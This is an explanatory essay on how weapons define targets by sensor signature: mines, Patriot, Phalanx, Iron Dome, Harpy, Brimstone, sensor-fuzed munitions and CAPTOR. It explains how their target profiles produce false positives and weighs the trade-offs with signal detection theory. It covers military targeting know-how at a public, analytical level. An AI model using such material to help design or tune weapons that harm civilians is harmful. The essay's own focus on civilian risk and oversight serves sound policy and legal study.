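# How weapons define targets by sensor signature, and how those definitions fail

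## What a target profile is and the ways it can go wrong

A target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force or identifies an object to its crew as a target. Missile-defence systems, some torpedoes, some anti-tank munitions and landmines contain one. A landmine's profile is just a weight, which is about as simple as a profile can be. Richard Moyes gives indicative figures in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when more than about 10 kg presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when more than about 150 kg does. The anti-personnel mine's sensor is a pressure plate, and its only analysis is the compression of a spring.

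Treaty law defines an anti-personnel mine by its purpose, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but the spring in a pressure mine responds only to weight. If the threshold is about 10 kg, a one-year-old child can set the mine off. So can goats, sheep, large dogs, a full water can put down on a path, soldiers of the army that laid the mine, and any vehicle. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg excludes nearly everyone on foot, but a tractor, school bus or ambulance can set it off as well as a tank.

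The thresholds vary between models. In a later podcast, *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes puts the usual thresholds at 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and at perhaps 30 or 50 kg, or more, for anti-vehicle mines. The variation matters because most adults weigh more than 50 kg and could set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold that low. States have argued over "sensitive fuzes" because an anti-vehicle mine with a low enough threshold has nearly the same target profile as an anti-personnel mine, whatever its makers call it.

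### Attacking a "what"

The mine follows a sequence that the Article 36 paper calls sensor, analysis, force. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine compares the data with stored conditions, and if the data meet those conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place. No person assesses the data before the weapon applies force. The sequence is limited to a certain area and period, which may be a minefield and the years it lies there, or the area around a ship during the few minutes its crew switches on a defensive gun.

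With guns, artillery shells and ordinary bombs, the crew picks a place and time at which it believes the target will be. The target can be anything, since the weapon needs no model of it. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when", and such attacks go wrong when the intelligence is bad or a shell lands short. A weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what". Its commander does not know exactly when or where it will strike. This is much of its appeal, because it can hit things whose position nobody knows, and can react faster than a person or wait far longer. But somebody has to describe the target in advance, in terms of what the sensor can detect.

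A weapon with only a pressure sensor can represent the world only as pressure. Other weapons use the shape of a heat source, an acoustic signature or a radar signature, sometimes with speed and direction added. As Minor and colleagues explain, defining and detecting a target takes two steps, and meaning can be lost at either. A designer turns a human idea, such as "enemy tank", into a pattern of readings. In the field, the weapon then compares readings from real objects with that pattern. When they match, the weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data", as Moyes puts it, whatever that source is.

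### Intended targets and matching objects

A target profile can only approximate what a weapon's designers and commanders meant it to attack. The Article 36 paper illustrates this with two overlapping circles, one containing the intended targets and the other containing everything that matches the profile. An object that matches the profile but is not an intended target is a false positive, such as a goat that sets off a mine. An intended target that does not match the profile is a false negative, such as a tank whose engine has been off all night when the munition above it homes on hot engines.

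The circles overlap more for some weapons than for others. Moyes's example of a close fit is a system that holds the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would share. The number of false positives also depends on where people use the weapon. A profile that covers any hot vehicle engine produces none in a desert that holds only enemy armour, but a great many on a road shared with civilians. If the weapon has a single shot, the civilian vehicles reduce its chance of hitting a military one, since any of them may draw the shot. Moyes argues that the gap between intent and performance is more likely to lead to an unintended outcome the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects it encounters.

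Designers can make a target profile match fewer objects by adding conditions or raising a threshold, but a profile that excludes more of the wrong objects also tends to miss more of the right ones. As an invented example, suppose a weapon measures engine heat on a scale from 0 to 100. The tanks it is meant to hit read from 55 to 95, and lorries read from 30 to 70. A threshold of 55 includes every tank but also the hotter lorries. Raising the threshold to just above 70 excludes every lorry but also the tanks that read from 55 to 70. Because the ranges overlap, no threshold can include every tank and exclude every lorry.

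Let T be the set of intended targets and P the set of objects that match the profile. The false positives are the objects in P that are not in T, written P \ T, and the false negatives are the objects in T that are not in P, written T \ P. Narrowing the profile removes objects from P, which can never add false positives or reduce false negatives, and usually adds some false negatives.

A second sensor that measures something else, such as the outline of the hull, may distinguish tanks from lorries with similar heat signatures, and a redrawn profile can then reduce both errors at once. If the sensors are fixed, however, somebody has to choose which error to tolerate. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons, requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".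 It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging anything.

Some participants in the international debate have proposed adding a second profile for things the weapon must not hit, so that it fires at x unless y is near. Ambulances are the usual example. The Article 36 paper objects that a protective profile is subject to both errors too. The weapon would hold fire for objects that merely resemble an ambulance, but would not hold fire for a real ambulance without the expected signature, perhaps because mud covers its emblem. Moyes also worries that the scheme shifts the job of identifying civilians onto civilians themselves.

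The errors that testing reveals depend on which objects the testers include. Moyes argues that it would be wrong to test an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that the weapon attacks only armoured vehicles. Such a trial can count false negatives but not false positives, because every object in it is an intended target. The problem is worse with a learned recogniser, a classifier that learns from example images or radar returns instead of following written rules. Objects that look nothing like the target to a person may trigger it, so testers cannot easily guess what to include.

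### Specification error, distribution shift and input error

Two false positives can look alike from outside and have quite different causes.

A specification error is a fault in the profile itself, which admits things it should exclude or excludes things it should admit. For example, a harbour battery might fire on any vessel approaching faster than 30 knots because its designers had attack boats in mind. It would then also fire on a passenger ferry that has served the harbour for years and approaches at 35 knots. The profile is too broad, even though the radar measures the ferry correctly and the battery is in the harbour its designers planned for.

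Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions engineers designed or tested a profile for and the conditions in which a unit uses it. For example, engineers might tune an anti-tank munition on snow-covered ranges, where a warm patch of a certain size is nearly always a vehicle. An army might then fire it over a town in August, where metal roofs heated by the sun produce the same warm patches. Moyes, in the podcast with Minor and colleagues, calls a profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". On this view, the purpose of limiting the area and duration of a weapon's use is to keep it where those assumptions hold. As a related safeguard, the US directive requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, that somebody is monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use".

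An input error is a wrong or missing reading that makes an object match a profile its true properties would not match. It can happen even when the profile is sound and the setting is familiar. For example, an air-defence radar system keeps a record, called a track, of each moving object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. If an airliner and an enemy fighter cross paths and the computer swaps their tracks, the airliner is assigned the fighter's identity and the weapon could fire at it.

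The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, draws part of this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The paper lists the design of the target profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the software or fuse that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself as separate factors in a weapon's performance. A fuse that fires early is a familiar kind of malfunction, and it can happen without any fault in the target profile. The paper does not list a change of setting separately, though it warns elsewhere that the risk of striking the wrong thing may grow with the complexity of the surroundings. The US directive defines "failure" more loosely, covering everything from coding errors and malfunctions to decoys and "unanticipated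 situations on the battlefield".

Real cases often mix these faults. Suppose no fast ferry ran when the designers wrote the harbour battery's profile, but one began service last spring. An investigator could call the shooting a distribution shift, since the traffic had changed, or a specification error, since anybody could have foreseen a fast civilian boat. If the ferry was doing 28 knots and the radar read 32, there was also an input error. An input error is the easiest to isolate in principle, by checking whether the object would have matched the profile if every reading had been accurate. Telling a specification error from a distribution shift takes more judgement, because it depends on which conditions the designers should have considered. The label matters because after a specification error the profile goes back to its designers, whereas after a distribution shift investigators have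 to ask why a commander switched the weapon on in that place.

### Who selects the target

The harm a wrong match does depends on what happens between the match and the shot. The US directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an engagement but do not need permission to start one. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

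The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A target profile normally describes a class. If people release a weapon with only that description and it then fires on whatever fits, the weapon is autonomous under the American definition, however crude its electronics.

The ICRC's definition is similar. Under it, autonomous weapons "select and engage" targets without human intervention after activation, in response to sensor information and on the basis of a "generalized target profile", so the user cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The US directive excludes mines, but Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive's definition, as worded, covers landmines as well as missile interceptors.

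Semi-autonomous weapons also contain target profiles. The US definition of these weapons includes homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch. Each has a seeker, a sensor and processor that find a target and steer the munition towards it. Crews use tactics to make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are the ones the operator chose. If another object that fits the profile has moved into view, the seeker may home in on that object instead, even though the operator didn't choose it.

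Other systems label a track and leave the decision to fire to a crew. The directive classes systems that identify possible targets and cue operators to them as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator keeps the decision to engage. The ICRC leaves computerised decision aids outside its definition. These systems still apply a target profile, and a match produces a symbol on a screen. A crew with seconds to act may have little else to go on, so they may not catch a fault in the profile.

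The boundary between the categories is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they are arguably working from a class description again, and the directive does not specify whether the operator's original selection still covers those tanks. Policy also blurs the boundary, because some drones can complete the whole sequence alone but their users reserve the final decision for a person.

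These definitions may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text as the American definition in a draft dated November 3, two months after the deadline.

### Identification friend or foe

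Air defences can also get information from the target itself, through identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment that works alongside the radar sends a coded radio question, and a transponder aboard the aircraft automatically sends back a coded answer if it holds the right code. The air-defence system attaches this answer to the aircraft's track. Modern military versions encrypt the exchange, so an enemy cannot easily produce a valid answer. A valid answer is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is far weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may also fail to answer because its transponder has broken down, its crew loaded the wrong code or switched the set off, or its own wing is blocking the signal. Airliners carry transponders for air traffic control, but these answer civil questions and not the encrypted military one.

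Despite its name, IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly; any other aircraft remains unknown. An air-defence profile may reasonably include "no valid reply" as one of several conditions. Treating the lack of a valid reply as proof of hostility is a specification error, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would then match the profile.

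## How fielded weapons encode a class of target

### Motion

Patriot, the US Army's main surface-to-air missile system, tracks objects in the air by radar and compares each track with stored descriptions of how different kinds of missile fly. It identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

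Some missiles are easier to describe this way than others. A ballistic missile comes down faster and more steeply than an aircraft can fly, so little else in the sky matches its description. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, flies lower and heads for the battery. An aircraft descending towards a nearby airfield can follow much the same path, and in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft that did, killing its crew. Patriot's operators can hold fire after the computer has labelled a track, and their judgement is meant to make up for a loose description.

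A flight profile describes what an object is doing and reveals little about what it is, and this limit applies to air defences generally. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats missile defences, anti-aircraft systems and short-range guns as variations on one design that differ in range, among other things. A radar detects and tracks incoming objects, and a computer ranks them, selects among them and can attack without a person.

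Phalanx is a short-range, radar-guided American gun that several navies mount on their ships as a last defence against missiles. An object counts as a threat if it is fast and its course will bring it to the ship. This excludes an airliner cruising far overhead, which is not heading for the ship, and a gull flying straight at the ship, which is too slow. A friendly jet flying fast and directly at the ship could meet both conditions, since neither speed nor course shows who owns it. The profile is crude, but on the open sea few harmless things come within the gun's short range at that speed.

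The crew controls the gun mainly by deciding when it may fire automatically. The Ministry of Defence (2011) made the case for automatic fire in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, since superseded. British forces in Afghanistan were then using Phalanx and C-RAM, a type of system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs aimed at bases. The ministry argued that a person could not respond to incoming fire in time, and that the damage C-RAM could prevent in automatic mode justified any harm it might do to people and property nearby.

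The second argument is a judgement about which error does more harm, and the ministry gave no figures for either. The argument is persuasive for a base under mortar fire, where a missed bomb may kill people within seconds. It would be much weaker for the same weapon in a busy harbour in peacetime, where real attacks are rare and fast aircraft may be common.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries have automatic defences supervised by a person, all for attacks too sudden for a person to answer. That speed also leaves the supervisor very little time to stop an engagement.

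Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets and shells, selects targets by where they will land as well as how they move. Once an unguided rocket's motor has burned out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its path, so a computer can extend the radar track to a point on the ground. The system fires interceptors at rockets predicted to land in a defended area, such as a town or a base, and lets others fall, even if they are identical.

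This makes the profile more selective, and few aircraft fly along a rocket's arc. It also allows new errors. If a camp has grown up outside the boundary on the map, a rocket heading for it will not match the profile, even if the radar has measured everything correctly. An error in the predicted landing point can also put a rocket on the wrong side of the boundary. Operators can draw the boundary wider than the town, which uses some interceptors on rockets that would have missed but lets fewer dangerous ones through. Drones and cruise missiles steer in flight, so the system needs criteria other than a predicted landing point for them.

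### Radar transmissions

A radar has to transmit to work, and an anti-radiation missile homes on the transmission. The missile's computer compares features of the signal, such as frequency and pulse pattern, with a stored list of radar types, so it identifies the target only by model.

A signal of this kind is good evidence of what a radar is for. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles has few civilian counterparts, although one that only watches the sky or the sea may resemble a civilian set. The signal is much weaker evidence of who owns the radar, because states sell radars abroad and capture them in war, and two opposing armies may use the same model. The receiver also detects only the transmitter. A radar lorry parked beside a clinic gives the same signal as one alone in a field, so someone has to check for the clinic by other means.

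With an ordinary anti-radiation missile, the aircrew can often choose a particular radar as the target before launch. The aircraft's receivers may already have detected that radar, and the crew may know roughly where it is. The missile then flies for a few minutes at most, and its seeker mostly has to find the same radar again.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small uncrewed aircraft that circles until it finds a target to dive into), works with much less prior knowledge. It can stay over an area for up to nine hours, searching for radars and attacking them without human supervision, according to *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA. The Wall Street Journal (2018) described it as fully autonomous because it needs no permission to strike once it has found a target. By then five countries had bought it, and China had reportedly copied it.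 In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz treated weapons that select and engage targets on their own as rare exceptions, and Harpy is the example writers usually give.

A radar that is switched off does not match the profile, so a missile that passes over in a minute may miss it. A munition that searches for nine hours is far more likely to be there when the radar comes on, but it is also more likely to encounter unintended radars that match the profile. If such radars started transmitting at a steady rate, a nine-hour search would be exposed to 54 times as many of them as a ten-minute flight. No one checks the match before the munition dives. The user's safeguards are the list of radar types, the search area and the length of the search, which the user must set before launch.

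### Radar echoes at sea

Other seekers send out radar pulses and measure the echoes. This method works well at sea, because a steel ship returns a strong echo and the water around it is a fairly plain background. A typical anti-ship missile flies to the area where its operators expect the target to be, turns on its radar to search, and homes in on a ship it finds. The New York Times (2023) classed Harpoon, an American missile of this kind, among weapons with "limited autonomy", a phrase it took from the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

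A strong echo shows that something large and metallic is there, but it could come from a tanker or a ferry as well as a frigate. The weapon therefore depends heavily on the crew's knowledge of where the enemy ship is and what else is near it. That knowledge goes out of date during the flight, because a ship at 30 knots can cover more than 9 km in ten minutes, in any direction. If v is the ship's greatest speed and t the time since it was last seen, the ship lies somewhere within a circle of area πv²t². Doubling the time quadruples the area the missile may have to search and, where traffic is evenly spread, the expected number of other ships inside it. A strong echo may describe the target well enough for a short flight over empty sea but be far too broad a description for a long flight across a shipping lane.

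Designers have responded with seekers meant to tell one ship from another. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) describes a 2013 test off southern California in which a B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile. Halfway through the flight, the missile broke contact with its operators. Its software then selected one of three ships, and the missile hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter. Choosing among three ships is much easier than finding the right one in a strait full of traffic.

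The Ministry of Defence's 2011 note similarly distinguished objects that are simple to recognise automatically, such as a particular class of warship or a tank in uncluttered surroundings, from difficult ones, such as a person in a crowd or a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic.

### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British anti-vehicle missile whose history shows what can happen when an armed force takes a weapon designed for tanks in the open into a war where the enemy drives in traffic. CSIS traces it to a 1982 Royal Air Force (RAF) requirement for an autonomous, all-weather missile that could be fired from a distance. It was meant for use against the Warsaw Pact's massed armour. The government cancelled the programme in 1990 and restarted it in 1992, and the missile entered service in March 2005, long after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved.

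*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, describes how the original version of the missile worked. The RAF wanted little work for the aircrew, several kills in one pass, and a "fire and forget" missile, meaning one that would find its target after launch without further help. Before launch, the crew enters a target position, the points where the search should start and stop, and the distance at which the missile should destroy itself. The missile cannot select a target before it reaches the start point, so it can pass over friendly troops on the way without targeting them.

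Past that point a narrow radar beam sweeps the ground ahead of the missile. The radar uses wavelengths of a few millimetres, short enough to produce a detailed image. According to CSIS, recognition software evaluates the image. The intended targets were tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence units. If the missile finds nothing suitable, it destroys itself.

CSIS calls the search area a "kill box". The RAF description reproduced by Think Defence, a British defence website, calls this kind of attack indirect mode, in which the aircraft's crew cannot see the targets or their position. In direct mode the pilot selects a target with a sight on the aircraft. A crew could also launch a salvo in which each missile attacks a different vehicle in a column, or one in which up to twelve missiles search different patches of ground.

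The box is needed because an enemy tank and an allied tank of the same model return the same radar echo, so the software cannot distinguish them. The crew has to know that only the enemy has vehicles in the box, or at least that everybody else's vehicles there return echoes that are different enough to tell apart.

Mulholland reports that 21 of the 22 missiles the RAF fired in its evaluation trials hit their targets. The trials covered every attack mode and both stationary and moving targets. This is good evidence that the missile could find and hit the targets the testers had set out. It shows little about false positives unless other vehicles were on the range, and Mulholland mentions none. The briefing also lists urban surroundings under future work on the seeker's software, which suggests that the RAF did not consider that version ready for use in towns.

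By then Britain was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that Brimstone's radar seeker and fire-and-forget use had been a problem for military planners since the missile entered service. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that the rules of engagement, the orders that determine when forces may fire, required a person to watch the attack until impact. It adds that a school bus full of children looked much the same on the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

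This account comes from a trade magazine, and official statements from the time are vaguer. The ministry told FlightGlobal only that it wanted "to make existing weapons more suitable for the environment they're operating in".

Brimstone's original profile described armoured vehicles, so if the software worked as intended, it should have ignored both the bus and the pickup. To attack insurgents by radar search, the RAF would have had to widen the profile to include ordinary vehicles, and then every farmer's pickup in the kill box would have matched too. A sharper radar would not have helped, because an insurgent's truck differs from a farmer's in who is in it and what they are doing, and a radar echo does not show either.

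Keeping the original profile would have been little better. Insurgents in Iraq had hardly any armour. Most armoured vehicles on Iraqi roads belonged to coalition or Iraqi government forces, so a missile that searched for armour there would mainly have found friendly vehicles. Both the surroundings and the intended targets had changed since the designers wrote the profile.

The RAF therefore let a person select the target. It bought Dual Mode Brimstone, which added a laser seeker to the existing radar, as an urgent operational requirement (a fast purchase for a current war). CSIS dates this to 2007 and Army Technology to May 2008. Somebody points a laser at the chosen object, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. In a purely laser-guided attack, the missile needs no description of a vehicle, because the person choosing the target can see whether it is a bus.

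Keeping a laser on a fast vehicle among others is difficult, so the new missile could also combine the two sensors. CSIS describes a seeker that switches between laser and radar as it tracks such a target. The radar then follows one vehicle that a person has already picked out, which is easier than searching an area for any member of a class. It could still switch to a neighbouring vehicle by mistake. According to CSIS, the RAF had 300 older missiles converted under the urgent purchase.

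The aircrews first fired Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009, more than four years after it entered service. For the next two years they fired it one missile at a time, with laser guidance. They first used the search mode in combat on 15 September 2011, near Sebha in Libya. *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, a British government news story published the next day, reports that NATO had located a large concentration of the Gaddafi government's armoured vehicles and that RAF Tornados fired about two dozen missiles at it, each guided by radar to a separate target. Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* gives the number as 24, fired from two aircraft, and describes the attack as the first combat use of the original radar-only missile, of which the RAF still had large stocks.

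Conditions near Sebha were close to those the designers had assumed. People had found the formation and judged it hostile before launch, and the radar only had to divide the vehicles among the missiles. Under the American definitions, the attack might count as semi-autonomous, since the operators had selected a specific group of targets.

The result is harder to assess. The RAF saw seven or eight vehicles on fire and thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others, which leaves most of the 24 missiles without a confirmed result. CSIS notes that nobody reported harm to civilians or their property, though a strike in a remote area may produce few reports. Brimstone's often-quoted success rate in Libya, about 98 per cent, does not resolve the uncertainty because it covers the whole campaign. Until that September morning, crews had fired single laser-guided missiles, so the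 rate mostly measures how well the missile hits an object that a person has picked.

In a 2011 note, the ministry accepted that data from Brimstone and the anti-radiation missile ALARM could support some autonomous operation where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little clutter. It thought the data unlikely to help in the crowded towns and coastal waters where it expected future unmanned aircraft to work.

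The search mode nevertheless stayed in the product. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), a manufacturer's brochure, lists laser guidance, combined guidance and fire-and-forget attack on several targets at once, and presents the operator's involvement as a way to meet "restrictive rules of engagement". MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists the same three modes. Think Defence reports that the ministry announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cleared Brimstone 3 for use on Protector, the RAF's remotely piloted aircraft. The restriction therefore applies to how a force uses the missile, and another force, or the same one in a different war, can decide differently.

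Britain announced in April 2022 that it would send Brimstone missiles to Ukraine within weeks for attacks on ground targets, according to Forces News' *Ukraine will use Brimstone missiles 'over the ground', Defence Secretary confirms* (2022). The War Zone's *Brimstone Precision-Guided Missiles Are Headed To Ukraine Within Weeks* noted that all previous customers had launched the missile from aircraft, so Ukraine would be the first confirmed user of a version for vehicles or ships. Ukraine reportedly built its own launcher, according to Forces News. The first evidence that the missile was in Ukraine appeared on 6 May 2022. Britain confirmed on 27 November that it had also supplied Brimstone 2, according to DefenseMirror's *Brimstone 2 Missiles to Challenge Russian Forces' Dominance in Ukraine* (2022). By May 2024, analysts for OSMP, an online collection of identified munitions, had found only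 launches from land and sea.

None of these reports establishes which mode Ukrainian crews used. The Armourer's Bench, a website about weapons, suggested that one video from May 2022 might show a salvo. A salvo would be weak evidence of radar search, because a crew on the ground would struggle to keep a separate laser on a target for each missile.

The search mode was designed for targets like the columns in which Russian armour moved, especially in the first months of the war. But Ukraine's own army drove many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and personnel carriers, so a radar profile for those vehicles would fit both sides, which is one of the conditions that make the mode dangerous. If crews did use it, avoiding friendly vehicles would have depended on where they set the search area and how recently somebody had checked who was in it.

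### Heat and shape

The threat that led to Brimstone also led to munitions that search for tanks as they fall. Defense Media Network names the American BLU-108 among the NATO weapons meant to destroy hundreds of Warsaw Pact vehicles an hour. An aircraft drops a bomb that releases ten BLU-108s, and each throws out four spinning warheads that scan the ground for heat. When a warhead's sensor passes over a matching object, the warhead fires a metal slug into it. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that use the same idea. Each shell carries two submunitions, which turn as they descend so that their sensors sweep the ground.

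Article 36 describes the target profile of such weapons as a "heat-shape". They treat a patch of ground that is warmer than its surroundings, and about the right size and outline, as an armoured vehicle. Because buses and lorries have warm engines too, most of these designs also measure something else. SMArt 155 adds millimetre-wave sensing, which responds to metal. BONUS and later versions of the BLU-108's warheads add a laser that measures the height of whatever is below, so they may reject a flat patch of hot tarmac that matches the heat-shape.

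A second sensor does not help a weapon tell two objects apart if they differ only in ways that neither sensor detects. A friendly tank matches the target definition perfectly. A burnt-out tank may also match while it is still warm, although hitting it wastes the shot and harms nobody. A heavy lorry may be warm, metallic and about as tall as a tank, in which case the weapon has to distinguish them by finer details of outline.

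These weapons make up for the gap mainly by limiting the search: each submunition sees a small circle of ground for a few seconds. The gunner's choice of place and time therefore determines what gets hit nearly as much as it would with an ordinary shell, and the profile only has to pick a vehicle out of that circle. If the gunner aims at a column that scouts can see, the circle should contain few unexpected vehicles, but if the target is a crossroads where somebody saw tanks half an hour ago, any kind of vehicle may be there. The gunner cannot call the munition back in either case.

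A submunition that finds no target could lie on the ground and become, in effect, a mine. Article 36 notes that the law limits the number of sensor-fuzed submunitions and how long they stay active. These limits come mainly from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, is designed to engage a single target object, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. SMArt 155 and BONUS, already in service when states agreed on the treaty, carry two submunitions each and are exempt. The American bomb scatters forty warheads, far over the limit, but the United States has not joined the treaty.

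### Sound

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a US Navy mine of the Cold War that has since left service. Ships, submarines or aircraft laid the mine, a capsule moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. When the mine detected sound that matched a submarine's, it released the torpedo, which then searched for the submarine with its own sonar.

Submarines and surface ships sound different enough for a mine to tell them apart, and CAPTOR was meant to ignore surface traffic. This makes it much more selective than a contact mine, which any hull can set off. A weapon that holds the signatures of individual enemy ships, Article 36's example of a close fit, would be more selective still. A profile for all submarines would include friendly and neutral ones, and excluding them by sound requires recordings that are good enough and up to date. A vessel's sound changes with its speed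 and the state of its machinery, and the sea alters the sound before it reaches the mine. IFF cannot help, because its radio signals do not travel far through seawater.

CAPTOR also applied two target descriptions in succession. The mine released the torpedo when a contact matched the first, and the torpedo then used the second to select what to hit. If a second vessel was nearby, the torpedo could in principle home on it even though the mine had not matched it.

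*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) observes that people can make parts of the decision to use force further in advance with autonomous weapons than with traditional ones. With moored mines that release torpedoes, an officer may approve the minefield weeks or months before a torpedo leaves its capsule, and no crew is listening when it does. The navy has to rely on where it lays the mines, on keeping its own submarines out of the area, and on the mines' limited life.

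### The families compared

Of the readings in the table below, only an IFF reply indicates an object's nationality, and none indicates anyone's intentions. Commanders and crews have to account for both by choosing where and when to use the weapon, or by looking at the target themselves.

| Weapon | What it measures | What stands for the target | What else can match | What makes up for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
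| Patriot, against missiles | Movement by radar; IFF reply | A missile's flight profile with no valid reply | Aircraft on a similar path whose IFF has failed | Crew's power to hold fire |
| Phalanx | Speed and course by radar | A fast object heading for the ship | Friendly aircraft or missiles on the same course | Short range; crew's choice of when to allow automatic fire |
| Iron Dome | Path by radar | A rocket's arc that ends in a defended area | Harmless objects on a similar arc; rockets whose landing point the computer has misjudged | Operators' map of defended areas; supervision |
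| Anti-radiation missile | Radio signals | Transmissions of a listed radar type | The same or a similar radar in friendly, neutral or civilian hands | Crew's prior detection of a particular radar; short flight |
| Harpy | Radio signals | Transmissions of a listed radar type | As above, over a search of up to nine hours | Choice of area, radar types and search time before launch |
| Anti-ship missile that searches an area | Radar echo | A ship-sized echo, or in newer designs a kind of ship | Merchant ships, ferries, other navies' ships | Recent knowledge of the target's position; narrow search area |
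| Brimstone, search mode | Detailed radar echo | The shape of an armoured vehicle | Friendly armour; civilian vehicles if the profile is wide enough | Kill box; self-destruction; rules that restrict the mode |
| Brimstone, laser or combined mode | Reflected laser light, with radar tracking in combined mode | The object a person has marked | A neighbouring vehicle, if tracking slips | A person who watches and selects the target |
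| BLU-108, SMArt 155, BONUS | Heat, usually with height or metal | A warm patch of a vehicle's size and outline | Lorries, buses, friendly armour, warm wrecks | Small search circle; a search of seconds; self-destruction |
| CAPTOR | Underwater sound | The noise of a submarine | Friendly or neutral submarines | Location of the minefield; control of friendly submarines; limited life |

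## What statistics predict about rare errors

How often a weapon strikes the wrong thing depends on its target profile and on what is in front of it. Even an excellent profile will match mostly friends if enemies are scarce enough, and a mediocre one may do little harm when nearly everything in view is an enemy. Part of the arithmetic behind this comes from signal detection theory, which Scurich (2022) traces to work on radar in the Second World War.

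### Two error rates and one threshold

A profile has a hit rate, which is the share of intended targets that match it, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of all other objects that match it. Suppose a radar scores each object for how much its flight resembles a missile's, and the weapon treats everything above a threshold as a missile. The scores for missiles and aircraft each form a bell curve, and the two groups overlap, as tanks and lorries did on engine heat.

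The theory treats the separation of the two curves and the position of the threshold as separate quantities. The distance between the curves' peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). If both curves have the same spread, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test. One person recognises 84 per cent of the faces seen earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16 per cent of the new ones. Another recognises 98 per cent but wrongly claims 50 per cent. The first person gets 84 per cent of answers right and the second only 74 per cent, yet d′ is about 2 for both, which means that their memories are equally good and the second person says yes more readily.

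The same holds for a sensor. Depending on where its threshold is set, a weapon with a d′ of 2 could match 84 per cent of missiles and 16 per cent of aircraft, 98 per cent of missiles and 50 per cent of aircraft, or 50 per cent of missiles and about 2 per cent of aircraft. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, which only better information can raise.

Where the threshold should go depends on how common the targets are and what each mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, add up the four possible outcomes, each weighted by its value and its probability, and choose the threshold with the highest total. Their sum leads to a simple rule. Lowering the threshold slightly lets in a few more objects, some of them enemies and some friends. It is worth doing as long as the enemies it adds save more than the friends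 it adds cost. So the weapon should treat a reading as a target only if

how many times likelier the reading is from an enemy than from a friend > friends per enemy × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss).

If there are 1,000 friends for each enemy, and a miss and a false positive are equally bad, a weapon should treat a reading as an enemy only if an enemy is more than 1,000 times as likely as a friend to produce it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, that threshold falls to 10 times. Lynn and Barrett (2014) explain in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* that the threshold should be higher when targets are rare and false positives are serious, and lower when targets are common and misses are serious. The mathematics doesn't determine how bad each mistake is, and Scurich calls the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment".

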